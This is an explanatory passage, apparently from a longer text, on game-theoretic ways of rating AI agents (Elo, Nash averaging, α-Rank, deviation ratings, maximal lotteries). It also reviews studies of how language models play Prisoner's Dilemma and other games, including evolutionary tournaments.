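α-Rank scores agents by how long an evolutionary process spends on each of them. Other ratings start from the same table of results but score each agent against an equilibrium. Their designers wanted to fix two problems with ordinary ratings, which can't represent cycles and which change when a test contains near-copies of the same agent or task.

### What averages and Elo ratings miss

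The simplest rating is an agent's average score. The best-known alternative is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. It gives each player a single number r and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. After each match the loser gives points to the winner, and more if the result was a surprise. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If every pair plays equally often, Elo therefore ranks players by average win rate.

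One number per player is not enough to describe a cycle. Rock, Paper and Scissors all get the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts an even match between any two of them, although one always beats the other. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same failure among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a policy network always beat the program Zen. Zen beat a version with a value network 60% of the time, and the value-network version beat the policy-network version 70% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles, predicted all three winners correctly.

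The extension doesn't solve the problem of copies, however. Suppose that agent A beats B in 80% of their matches, B beats C in two-thirds, and C beats A in two-thirds. Two copies of the same agent each win half their matches against each other. The average win rates then depend on how many copies are in the test:

| Agents in the test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 57% | 43% | 50% |
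| A second copy of B | 64% | 46% | 44% |
| A second copy of C | 49% | 51% | 50% |

Adding a second C reverses the original ranking, although no agent's abilities have changed. Someone who wanted B to win could do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident when a company enters several versions of one model or when ten tasks in a test suite all require the same skill.

Copies of an agent distort Elo's predictions even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each agent, the best-fitting Elo ratings predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because most of the data now come from close matches against B.

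### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a rating called Nash averaging, which handles both cycles and copies. The first step is to convert win rates into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning. With logarithms to base 2, odds of 4 to 1 become 2, odds of 2 to 1 become 1, and an even match becomes 0. The three agents above have this table:

| | against A | against B | against C |
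|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The table is antisymmetric, meaning that each agent's entry against another is the negative of the other's entry against it. We can therefore read it as a symmetric zero-sum game in which two players each choose an agent. As in the lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors game, each agent's equilibrium probability is proportional to the stake between the other two. The stakes are 1 between B and C, 1 between C and A, and 2 between A and B, so the equilibrium probabilities are 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C.

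An agent's rating, or Nash average, is its average log-odds against an opponent drawn from this equilibrium. For A, this is

¼ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

B and C also get 0, so the three agents tie. If we add a weak agent D that loses to each of them two-thirds of the time, D gets a rating of −1 and zero probability in the equilibrium, so the other ratings don't change.

Adding a second copy of C gives the game many equilibria, because the two copies can split C's probability of 1/2 in any way. Nash averaging uses the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which spreads probability as evenly as possible. Here it gives each copy 1/4, and all four agents are still rated 0. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one such equilibrium and that adding copies never changes the ratings.

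If one agent is more likely than not to beat each of the others, it gets all the equilibrium probability, and the rest are rated only on how they do against it. A small change in win rates can therefore make the ratings jump. If C beat A in 50.1% of matches instead of two-thirds, the cycle would remain and all three agents would still tie at 0. At 49.9%, A would be favored against both others, and B's rating would fall to −2. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these jumps but prove a weaker kind of stability, in which a mixture that no opponent can beat in one table is only slightly beatable in a similar one.

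Nash averaging can also rate agents on tasks. One player picks an agent, and the other picks a task and wants the agent to do badly. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published scores for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed better than humans because too many of the games suited the programs.

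However, the result may depend more on the task player's aims than on the agents. Suppose X scores 0.9 on 99 tasks and 0.2 on one odd task, while Y scores 0.3 on everything. In equilibrium, the task player puts a probability of at least 6/7 on the odd task, and the maximum-entropy equilibrium uses exactly 6/7. X then averages 0.9 × 1/7 + 0.2 × 6/7 = 0.3, the same as Y. Lanctot and colleagues call this adversarial task selection and object that an evaluator may collect a great deal of data but end up judging the agents on a handful of tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves say that an evaluator may have good reason to disagree with the equilibrium's weights.

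### What exploitability certifies

In a two-player zero-sum game, we can also judge an agent by how badly it could lose. The exploitability of a strategy x is

v − min over y of u(x, y),

where v is the value of the game to the player using x, and u(x, y) is her expected payoff against y. In the lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors game, always throwing Scissors has an exploitability of 1, always throwing Rock 0.5, and always throwing Paper 0.1. Throwing each a third of the time has an exploitability of about 0.17, and the equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 0.

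An exploitability of 0.1 guarantees that a player will average no more than 0.1 below the value of the game against any opponent. A player with an exploitability of zero is using an equilibrium strategy, but she may not do well against weak opponents, as the random program's poor placing in the Rock-Paper-Scissors tournaments showed.

The guarantee doesn't extend to other games. For games in general, Wellman and colleagues use a related measure, the regret of a strategy profile, which is the most any player could gain by switching strategies alone. A profile with zero regret is a Nash equilibrium. But regret describes all the players' strategies together, so zero regret doesn't protect a player when the others depart from the profile, as when a stag hunter's partner hunts hare.

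To calculate exploitability exactly, we need the best possible reply to the agent. In a small game, a computer can find it by working backwards through every position, but this is impossible in a game as large as no-limit Texas hold'em or Go. Researchers instead train an opponent to beat the agent. The opponent's winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, but if the opponent fails to win, the agent may still have a weakness that a better opponent would find. For example, the algorithms trained against the Rock-Paper-Scissors tournament programs exposed weaknesses that matches among the programs had not, and more training might have exposed others. The problem is harder for a language model that negotiates in ordinary text, because there is no short list of possible moves to search.

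Exploitability is easy to calculate within a table of measured results, because we only have to check the agents in it. But the result covers only those agents. An AlphaGo version that none of the other six can beat has zero exploitability in their seven-by-seven table, but it could still lose to a program outside the table.

### A second copy of Rock

We can compare Nash averaging with α-Rank by adding a duplicate to ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The calculation below follows directly from the two definitions and doesn't come from a published source.

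The two copies of Rock have combined equilibrium probability r, and Paper and Scissors have probabilities p and s. Either copy of Rock earns s − p on average, Paper earns r − s and Scissors earns p − r. These average payoffs must all be zero, so r = p = s = 1/3. The maximum-entropy equilibrium splits Rock's probability equally, giving each copy 1/6. Every strategy has a Nash average of 0, as it did before Rock was copied.

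Nash averaging scores agents by their payoff rather than their equilibrium probability. If it ranked them by probability, two copies of Rock would each fall below Paper and Scissors just because Rock was duplicated.

For α-Rank, take one large population and very strong selection. A winning mutant then always takes over and a losing one never does. Each mutation is equally likely to introduce any of the three strategies not in use, which leads to these probabilities of a takeover at each step:

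- From either copy of Rock, Paper takes over with probability 1/3.
- From Paper, Scissors takes over with probability 1/3.
- From Scissors, one copy of Rock or the other takes over with probability 2/3.

The population also occasionally drifts from one copy of Rock to the other, but this doesn't affect their combined share. In the long run, the population must enter each type of throw as often as it leaves it. Writing R, P and S for the shares of time spent on each type, we get

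R × 1/3 = P × 1/3 = S × 2/3.

Rock and Paper therefore have equal shares and Scissors has half as much, so the shares are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Each copy of Rock has 1/5, so Paper now ranks first alone, whereas all three throws tied at 1/3 without the duplicate. With k copies of Rock, Rock and Paper each get k/(2k + 1) and Scissors gets 1/(2k + 1), so Scissors' share approaches zero as k grows.

This change in the scores can be accurate. If people try Rock-like programs twice as often as others, populations of Scissors will fall twice as fast, and α-Rank describes this correctly. But if the second Rock is only there because an evaluator listed the same program twice, we learn nothing about the programs from the change. Halving each copy's chance of appearing as a mutant restores the original shares. An evaluator who uses α-Rank as a description therefore needs evidence about how often people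 try each kind of agent. Nash averaging doesn't need this evidence, but it also doesn't describe what a population would do.

### Models, rivals and prompts

The same problem of copies affects ratings of language models. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and choose between two models' answers, so the prompts people happen to submit determine which skills count most. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who repeatedly release whichever new model gets the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skill most common among the prompts, whereas they continued to improve across different skills under an equilibrium rating.

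The equilibrium rating comes from a game with three players. A "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, and a third player picks a prompt. The king gets between −1 and 1 depending on whose answer a judge prefers, and the rebel gets the negative of that score. If both pick the same model, the rebel gets −1, which discourages them from making the same choice. The prompt player earns more when the two answers differ more in quality, so this player looks for prompts that separate the models rather than hard ones.

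This game is not zero-sum, so its equilibria are not interchangeable and the ratings depend on which one the evaluator picks. Liu and colleagues start with players who choose almost at random, let them respond to one another more and more accurately, and use the equilibrium they approach. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this method in 1995 as the limiting logit equilibrium. It usually starts by giving every strategy the same probability, so adding copies of a strategy can change which equilibrium the players approach. With one prompt of type A and nine copies of a prompt of type B, for example, the players would start with 90% on B. Liu and colleagues therefore use a measure they call "affinity entropy", based on how similar the payoffs of different strategies are, to start with equal probability on each distinct type. A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching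 from the equilibrium to that model, and it is usually negative.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts from the arena-hard-v0.1 benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of models eight times on every prompt. At first the equilibrium rankings were close to Elo's, with a few models a place or two higher or lower. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, it had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500. When they chose the equilibrium with the standard measure of entropy instead, the copies did change the equilibrium ranking.

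The experiment shows that the method resists exact copies of prompts. This resistance is not guaranteed for prompts that are merely similar, although the rankings changed only gradually. The experiment is weaker evidence about which model was best, because the winning model was also the judge. Liu and colleagues warn about this and say that their ranking is not an objective assessment.

### Deviation ratings

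Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, found a way to avoid choosing an equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing to one strategy in advance. Let q(s) be the probability of the strategy profile s. The rating of strategy a for player i is

Σ q(s) [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)],

which is the player's average gain from always using a while the others follow q. In equilibrium this is never positive.

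Marris and colleagues choose the ratings by minimizing the largest gain in the game. They fix the ratings that can't go any lower, then minimize the largest gain among the rest, and repeat until every strategy has a rating. Each step is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Several equilibria may produce the same ratings, so nobody has to choose between them.

Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change any deviation rating, whatever the number of players and whether or not the game is zero-sum. The players can divide the original strategy's probability between it and the copy without affecting anyone's gains, and the copy's gain is the same as the original's, so the same sets of ratings are possible as before. In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings differ from Nash averaging only by a constant.

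Marris and colleagues applied the method to August 2024 results from LiveBench, which tests language models on 18 tasks. Two players chose models and a third chose a task on which the models' scores were far apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each with different strengths. Claude was good at generating code, for example, and Gemini at summarising.

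A tie like this can be informative, but deviation ratings also produce ties where an evaluator might want a ranking. In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter and a hare is worth 2, the procedure has both hunters hunt stag two-thirds of the time and both hunt hare one-third of the time. Switching to always hunting hare lowers a hunter's expected payoff by 2/3 × 1, and switching to always hunting stag lowers it by 1/3 × 2, so both strategies are rated −2/3. The two strategies also tie in every other symmetric two-strategy game with two strict equilibria where the players match. The method avoids the equilibrium selection problem in these games by leaving the two equilibria unranked.

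It also doesn't remove the influence of odd tasks. In the earlier example, X was much better than Y on 99 tasks and Y was slightly better on one. X and Y still tie in the three-player game that Marris and colleagues used for LiveBench, with a rating of about −0.05 each. The task player prefers the 99 tasks whenever the two model players pick different models, but earns nothing on any task when they pick the same one. The equilibrium can therefore have both model players choose Y on the odd task most of the time.

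Marris and colleagues defend such ties by saying that we need further assumptions to rank models with different strengths. That is true, but evaluators often have such assumptions. For example, someone who thinks all 100 tasks matter equally has a good reason to prefer X.

Their strongest argument for deviation ratings may be practical. In each of two games, they started with eight random strategies per player, repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones, and measured how far the survivors were from equilibrium in the full game. They could measure this distance exactly, because both games were small enough to search completely. Average scores and deviation ratings both brought the strategies closer to equilibrium in the zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in the other game.

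### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating evaluation as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. This avoids having to compare points in one game with seconds in another. It also doesn't assume that agents respond rationally to each other or that successful ones spread through a population, so most voting rules neither prescribe nor describe how agents play.

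In one example, three agents compete in five events. C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. A and C each win six of their ten comparisons, so Elo rates them equally. But C beats each of the others in a majority of events, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Some voting rules always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists, and some of those are also unaffected by adding copies of an agent.

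However, voting rules have their own trade-offs. If two groups of tasks each favour the same agent, we would expect that agent to win when the groups are combined. No rule that names a definite winner can guarantee this and also always choose the Condorcet winner. Lanctot and colleagues favour the maximal lottery, a rule that does both by giving each agent a probability of winning. These probabilities are an equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose an agent, and the payoff is the margin by which voters prefer one player's choice to the other's.

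Copies of tasks are different, because each task is a voter and an extra voter should normally count. X would therefore beat Y by 99 votes to 1. Lanctot and colleagues see this as an advantage, since an evaluator can give an important task more votes. Liu and colleagues reply that it makes voting unsuitable for a site where anyone can submit the same prompt hundreds of times. Which of them is right depends on where the tasks come from. Repetition may be a sensible way to weight tasks that an evaluator chose to represent what users need, but it means much less if anonymous visitors supplied them.

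### From one leaderboard to many

Maximal lotteries can also hide disagreements between groups of users. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with English and Spanish speakers and three models. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. Within each group, every preference is by 80% to 20%. If 49% of the users speak English, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 almost half the probability each, but if 51% do, it gives model 1 all of it.

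Khalaf and colleagues propose a "robust lottery" that does as well as possible in the worst case over a range of plausible mixtures of users. They tested it on votes from LMArena, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the most cautious robust lottery split it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. The robust lottery improved results for the groups the ordinary lottery served worst, with a modest loss for the groups the ordinary lottery served best.

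A person who wants a single chatbot has little reason to choose at random according to either lottery. Randomising protects a player from an opponent who can anticipate her choice, and a person choosing a chatbot has no opponent. The same is true of Nash averaging, whose equilibrium only determines how much each opponent counts in the ratings. In the three-agent cycle, C's equilibrium probability of 1/2 doesn't mean that a user should choose C half the time, that half of all users will, or that C should play differently. We can accept the equilibrium as a weighting because it handles copies and cycles well, without thinking that it is good advice or a good forecast.

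*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using the equilibrium as advice. Its method, NashEval, predicts a separate equilibrium for each prompt and treats the models with positive probability as the winners for that prompt. A service that directs prompts to different models could pick the winner that best suits its purposes.

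Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten language models and 8,742 prompts, with preferences from three simulated voters based on separate judges. They measured exploitability, here the largest margin by which voters prefer some other choice of model. NashEval's average was 0.38, compared with 0.42 for one maximal lottery used on every prompt and about 0.40 for the best rating that assumed no cycles. A margin of 0.38 is still large, since without ties it means that the best alternative would win 69% of the votes. They also say that NashEval beat every competitor head to head, but their figures show a simple rating without cycles ahead of it by 0.014 on this test. NashEval's advantage over the single lottery was clearer for five driving programs under different goals, where its exploitability was 0.07 and the lottery's was 0.11.

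## What tests of language models in games measure

To study how language models play games, researchers usually describe the rules in a prompt and ask for a move. Some compare the moves with a right answer, which is prescriptive because it requires a view of what the model should have done. Others describe one model by looking for a pattern in its moves. A few put many models or strategies into a population and let the successful ones multiply. Their results are also descriptive, but they describe a population under a selection rule that the experimenter chose.

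### Scoring moves against a right answer

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Each scenario has the structure of one of six simple games, and each model played a single round against a copy of itself.

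| Game | Scenarios | Socially best outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination (the players only have to match) | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes (they want to match but prefer different options) | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% |

The models reached the socially best outcome in 61% of cases, ranging from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The socially best outcome is the one with the highest total payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation. A model that always defects, as the game's only equilibrium requires, therefore scores zero. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98% on the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%, but a test that scored models on equilibrium play would rank Grok first.

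Total payoff is a sensible standard for someone who controls both agents or speaks for everyone affected. The cooperative agenda that Shoham and colleagues described uses this standard. Total payoff doesn't suit a single player who cares only about her own payoff. Even in the stag hunt, where hunting stag together is an equilibrium, a model may hunt hare because it predicts that its partner will too.

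Cobben and colleagues also tested prompts that described institutions such as a mediator, a binding contract or an exchange of messages. The mediator helped most, raising the rate of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, the rate of mutual disaster rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages, because models that read that the other side would yield often stood firm. Standing firm is the best response to a player who will yield, but it leads to disaster when both players do it.

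*GENSTRAT* (2026) scores models against equilibrium. Its benchmark has 50 games played for chips. The researchers could solve 27 of them, 26 exactly. Ten models played the same deals from both seats against the equilibrium strategy. In 24 of the solved games, the researchers also measured the regret of each decision, which is how many chips a model gave up compared with the best action, assuming equilibrium play in the rest of the deal.

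The newest models did well by this standard. At the decisions that *GENSTRAT* examined for exploitability, a best-responding opponent could win about 0.02 chips a deal from GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 on average from the leading group of models, and 0.13 from the weakest. These figures were calculated with every other move at equilibrium, so a model that also makes mistakes elsewhere could lose more. The easy games no longer distinguish the models, and those that distinguish them best are too large to solve, so the researchers could only have the models play one another. Those matches show who wins but not how far any model is from equilibrium. Low regret also doesn't show that a model can take advantage of a weak opponent, as the random program in the Rock-Paper-Scissors tournaments illustrated.

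### Describing how a model plays

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied five models from 2022 and 2023, the strongest of which was GPT-4. The models played ten-round games against each other and against simple fixed strategies. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. One fixed strategy defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against it, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest.

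Akata and colleagues fairly describe GPT-4 as unforgiving, but defecting was also the best response to this opponent, since each defection earned 10 and cooperating would have earned 8. GPT-4 defected throughout even when told in advance that the opponent would defect only once. It started cooperating again when told that the opponent sometimes makes mistakes.

GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes is harder to defend. Each player earned 10 if both chose her preferred option, 7 if both chose the other option, and nothing if their choices differed. People often solve this game by taking turns, so one opponent with a fixed strategy alternated between the options. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time and averaged 5 a round. It would have averaged 8.5 by following the alternation.

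When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast the opponent's next move, it correctly predicted the alternation from the fifth round onwards, so poor prediction didn't explain its failure to take turns. It began to do so only when the prompt made it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. In a further experiment with 195 people, this change to the prompt also helped GPT-4 and its human partners to coordinate.

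These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models had to answer with a single word or symbol, whereas newer models usually reason at length first. None of the newer studies discussed here repeats the turn-taking test. Cobben and colleagues report poor results in the Battle of the Sexes, but these come from single rounds, where players cannot take turns.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot experiments.

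The models played the dilemma for ten rounds and were told the number in advance. A player who cares only about her own payoff should defect in the tenth round, because nobody can punish her afterwards. Since that settles the tenth round, she has no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Claude Opus 4.6 nevertheless cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

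Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but admits that it may not apply backward induction to these decisions. We can't tell which from the moves alone. For Gemini, he points to a known theory in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating, then exploits it by defecting at the end. Gemini's moves fit that theory, but a model that had simply learned from its training text to defect in final rounds would make the same moves.

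One way to describe a player is to record how often it cooperates after each kind of previous round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. These figures can summarise thousands of moves, but they leave out anything that depends on the round number. A model of Gemini 3 Pro that used only the previous round would not predict its switch to defection in round ten.

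A description may also apply to only one version of a model. According to Affonso, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. He calls OpenAI's decline monotonic, but the larger and later GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o Mini. A trend like this is therefore a poor basis for predicting the next model's behaviour.

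Some researchers hope to use models in place of human participants. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce people's overall cooperation rates, and it includes preregistered predictions for games that nobody had yet tried on people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares models with people in repeated dilemmas on networks and finds that a match at the group level can hide differences between individuals.

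Groups of very different individuals can have the same average cooperation rate. The rate is 50% if half the members always cooperate and half never do, or if everyone decides by tossing a coin. But a policy of excluding persistent defectors would leave only cooperators in the first group and change little in the second. We therefore can't use a model that matches only the average to predict how such a policy would affect people.

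### Putting models into a population

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most had 24 players, with two copies each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. Each match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and lasted at most 30 rounds.

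Each tournament had five phases in which every player met every other. Let N be a strategy's number of copies, F its average score per move, and F̄ the average of F over all the strategies still present. Its provisional number of copies in the next phase was

N′ = N (F / F̄)².

Payne and Alloui-Cros squared the ratio to strengthen selection. They then rounded each number to a whole player and restored the total to 24 by removing copies of the lowest scorer or adding copies of the highest. The final populations were:

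| Models and chance of ending each round | Gemini | OpenAI | Most numerous at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6) |
| Older models, 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Newer models, 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer models, 25% | 2 | 2 | twelve-way tie (2 each) |
| Newer models, 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The Bayesian program infers which simple strategy its opponent is probably using and plays the best response to it. The "newer" models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, which are now old.

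Only the 75% tournament produced a dramatic result. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves there and GPT-4o Mini in 95.7%, and GPT-4o Mini had disappeared by the third phase. In theory, players have a reason to defect in these short matches. Suppose an opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. If we ignore the 30-round limit, always cooperating with this opponent earns an average of 3/0.75 = 4 points a match, while always defecting earns about 5.3. When the chance of ending after each round is 10%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14.

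Apart from Gemini, the only survivor was Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent. In matches that last 1.3 rounds on average, it behaves almost like a program that always defects. It therefore survived for much the same reason as Gemini, even though it cannot reason about the length of the match.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these conditions only once, so we can't tell how often the same strategies would survive. Their conclusion that Gemini is ruthless and OpenAI's models are trusting also doesn't hold for some newer models. In Affonso's later tests, GPT-4o Mini was still more cooperative than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini 3 Flash was far more cooperative than GPT-5 Nano.

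In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write strategies instead of choosing moves. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain language, 25 of each for every style of prompt, and had GPT-4o turn them into computer programs. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with the same payoffs that Payne and Alloui-Cros used. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake.

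The population had 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, a player drew a random strategy from the 25 with its attitude. After all the players had met, a copy of one player replaced another (a Moran process). Each player's chance of being copied was proportional to its total payoff, and the player to be replaced was chosen at random. The process continued until only one attitude remained. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of winning would equal its initial share of the population.

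Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash. He ran the process 500 times for each condition, compared with 100 times in the original. The table shows how often aggression took over, with the range across models and prompts:

| Starting population | Willis and colleagues | Zúñiga Bolívar |
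|---|---|---|
| One-third aggressive, no mistakes | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| One-third aggressive, with mistakes | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| Two-thirds aggressive, no mistakes | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| Two-thirds aggressive, with mistakes | 41–63% | 52–77% |

The main results held. Without mistakes, aggressive strategies won less often than their initial share in every condition, and mistakes usually helped them. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because an opponent can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. In both studies, asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy usually made the aggressive strategies more effective.

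The differences between companies are less certain. Zúñiga Bolívar had each company's model write the code for its own strategies, so a model might appear less aggressive because it programs badly. He also generated only one set of strategies per model and prompt. Repeating the population process 500 times reduces the effect of luck in that process, but not in which strategies the model wrote.

These experiments may also measure the models' skill more than cooperation. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned more than its aggressive ones against all three attitudes. Most selection rules remove a strictly dominated strategy, whatever its label. Because a player draws from all 25 strategies, one excellent aggressive strategy can't spread on its own. Willis and colleagues chose this design to study the typical response to a prompt, but users who could see which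 strategy earned most might copy only that one.

### Different rules, different survivors

We can test how much the update rule matters by applying several rules to the same payoffs. Willis and colleagues report these average payoffs per round for GPT-4o's strategies with the simplest prompt and no mistakes:

| | against Neutral | against Cooperative | against Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.26 | 2.09 | 1.81 |
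| Cooperative | 2.99 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |

Suppose the population has eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral. An aggressive player meets seven other aggressive players and averages (7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26)/11 = 1.94. A cooperative player meets all eight aggressive players and averages (8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99)/11 = 1.94. A neutral player gets the same, so no attitude starts with an advantage. Willis and colleagues found that aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its initial share of the population.

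The replicator equation predicts a different outcome from the same shares. In a very large population, everyone meets aggressive opponents two-thirds of the time. Aggressive players average a payoff of 1.93 and the others 2.03, so the aggressive share falls. The payoff gap widens as that share falls, and aggression dies out.

Payne and Alloui-Cros's rule gives a third result. All three attitudes have the same average score in the population of twelve, so the ratio F/F̄ is 1 for each of them and their numbers never change. Depending on the rule, the same strategies win two-thirds of the time, disappear, or stay equally common. None of the researchers made this comparison, but it follows from the published payoffs and rules.

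The rounding in Payne and Alloui-Cros's rule also affects their results. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if 2(F/F̄)² exceeds 2.5, which requires a score about 12% above average. Apart from the final adjustment to the total, it loses a copy only if its score is about 13% below average. Smaller advantages have no effect, however many phases they last. In the 25% tournament with newer models, the population didn't change at all. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperation and exploitation, but it may only mean that no strategy crossed these thresholds. Without rounding, a strategy that scored 10% above average in every phase would have more than doubled its share by the fifth.

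Group size also affects cooperation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three group dilemmas, such as sharing the cost of a public good. When users copied whichever setups earned most, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and earned little in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups helped sustain some cooperation in two of the games. Zúñiga Bolívar found that cooperation usually survived, but his players met in pairs, where they could retaliate against a particular defector, which is much harder in a large group.

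*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* notes that its model leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching, and anything else users care about besides payoff. To forecast what will happen to real agents, we would need evidence about how people choose and replace them. So far, these experiments provide the payoffs but rely on assumptions about users' choices.

### Recall, wording and goals

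The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may repeat the standard answer from memory without working it out. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory was of little use in their tournaments, because match lengths varied and some opponents were other language models. But textbooks also teach that cooperation is beneficial when a game is likely to continue. When Willis and colleagues disguised the dilemma, for example as a trade negotiation, the models still appeared to recognise it and produced familiar game-theoretic strategies.

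Games with unusual payoffs make a better test. A model that has only memorised the equilibrium of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors will throw each move a third of the time even in the lopsided version, while a model that can work out the new equilibrium will throw mostly Paper. An experimenter can generate any number of payoff tables that no textbook contains.

Wording has large effects on models' choices even when the game stays the same. Cobben and colleagues found that adding numerical payoffs to their Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories made models choose the equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and the socially best outcome 10.6 points less often. When they removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium 91% of the time. In Coordination, shuffling the order of the options cut success by 10.5 points, so some of the models' apparent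 skill at coordinating came from a tendency to pick the first option.

Comparing two of the recent studies shows how far results can move:

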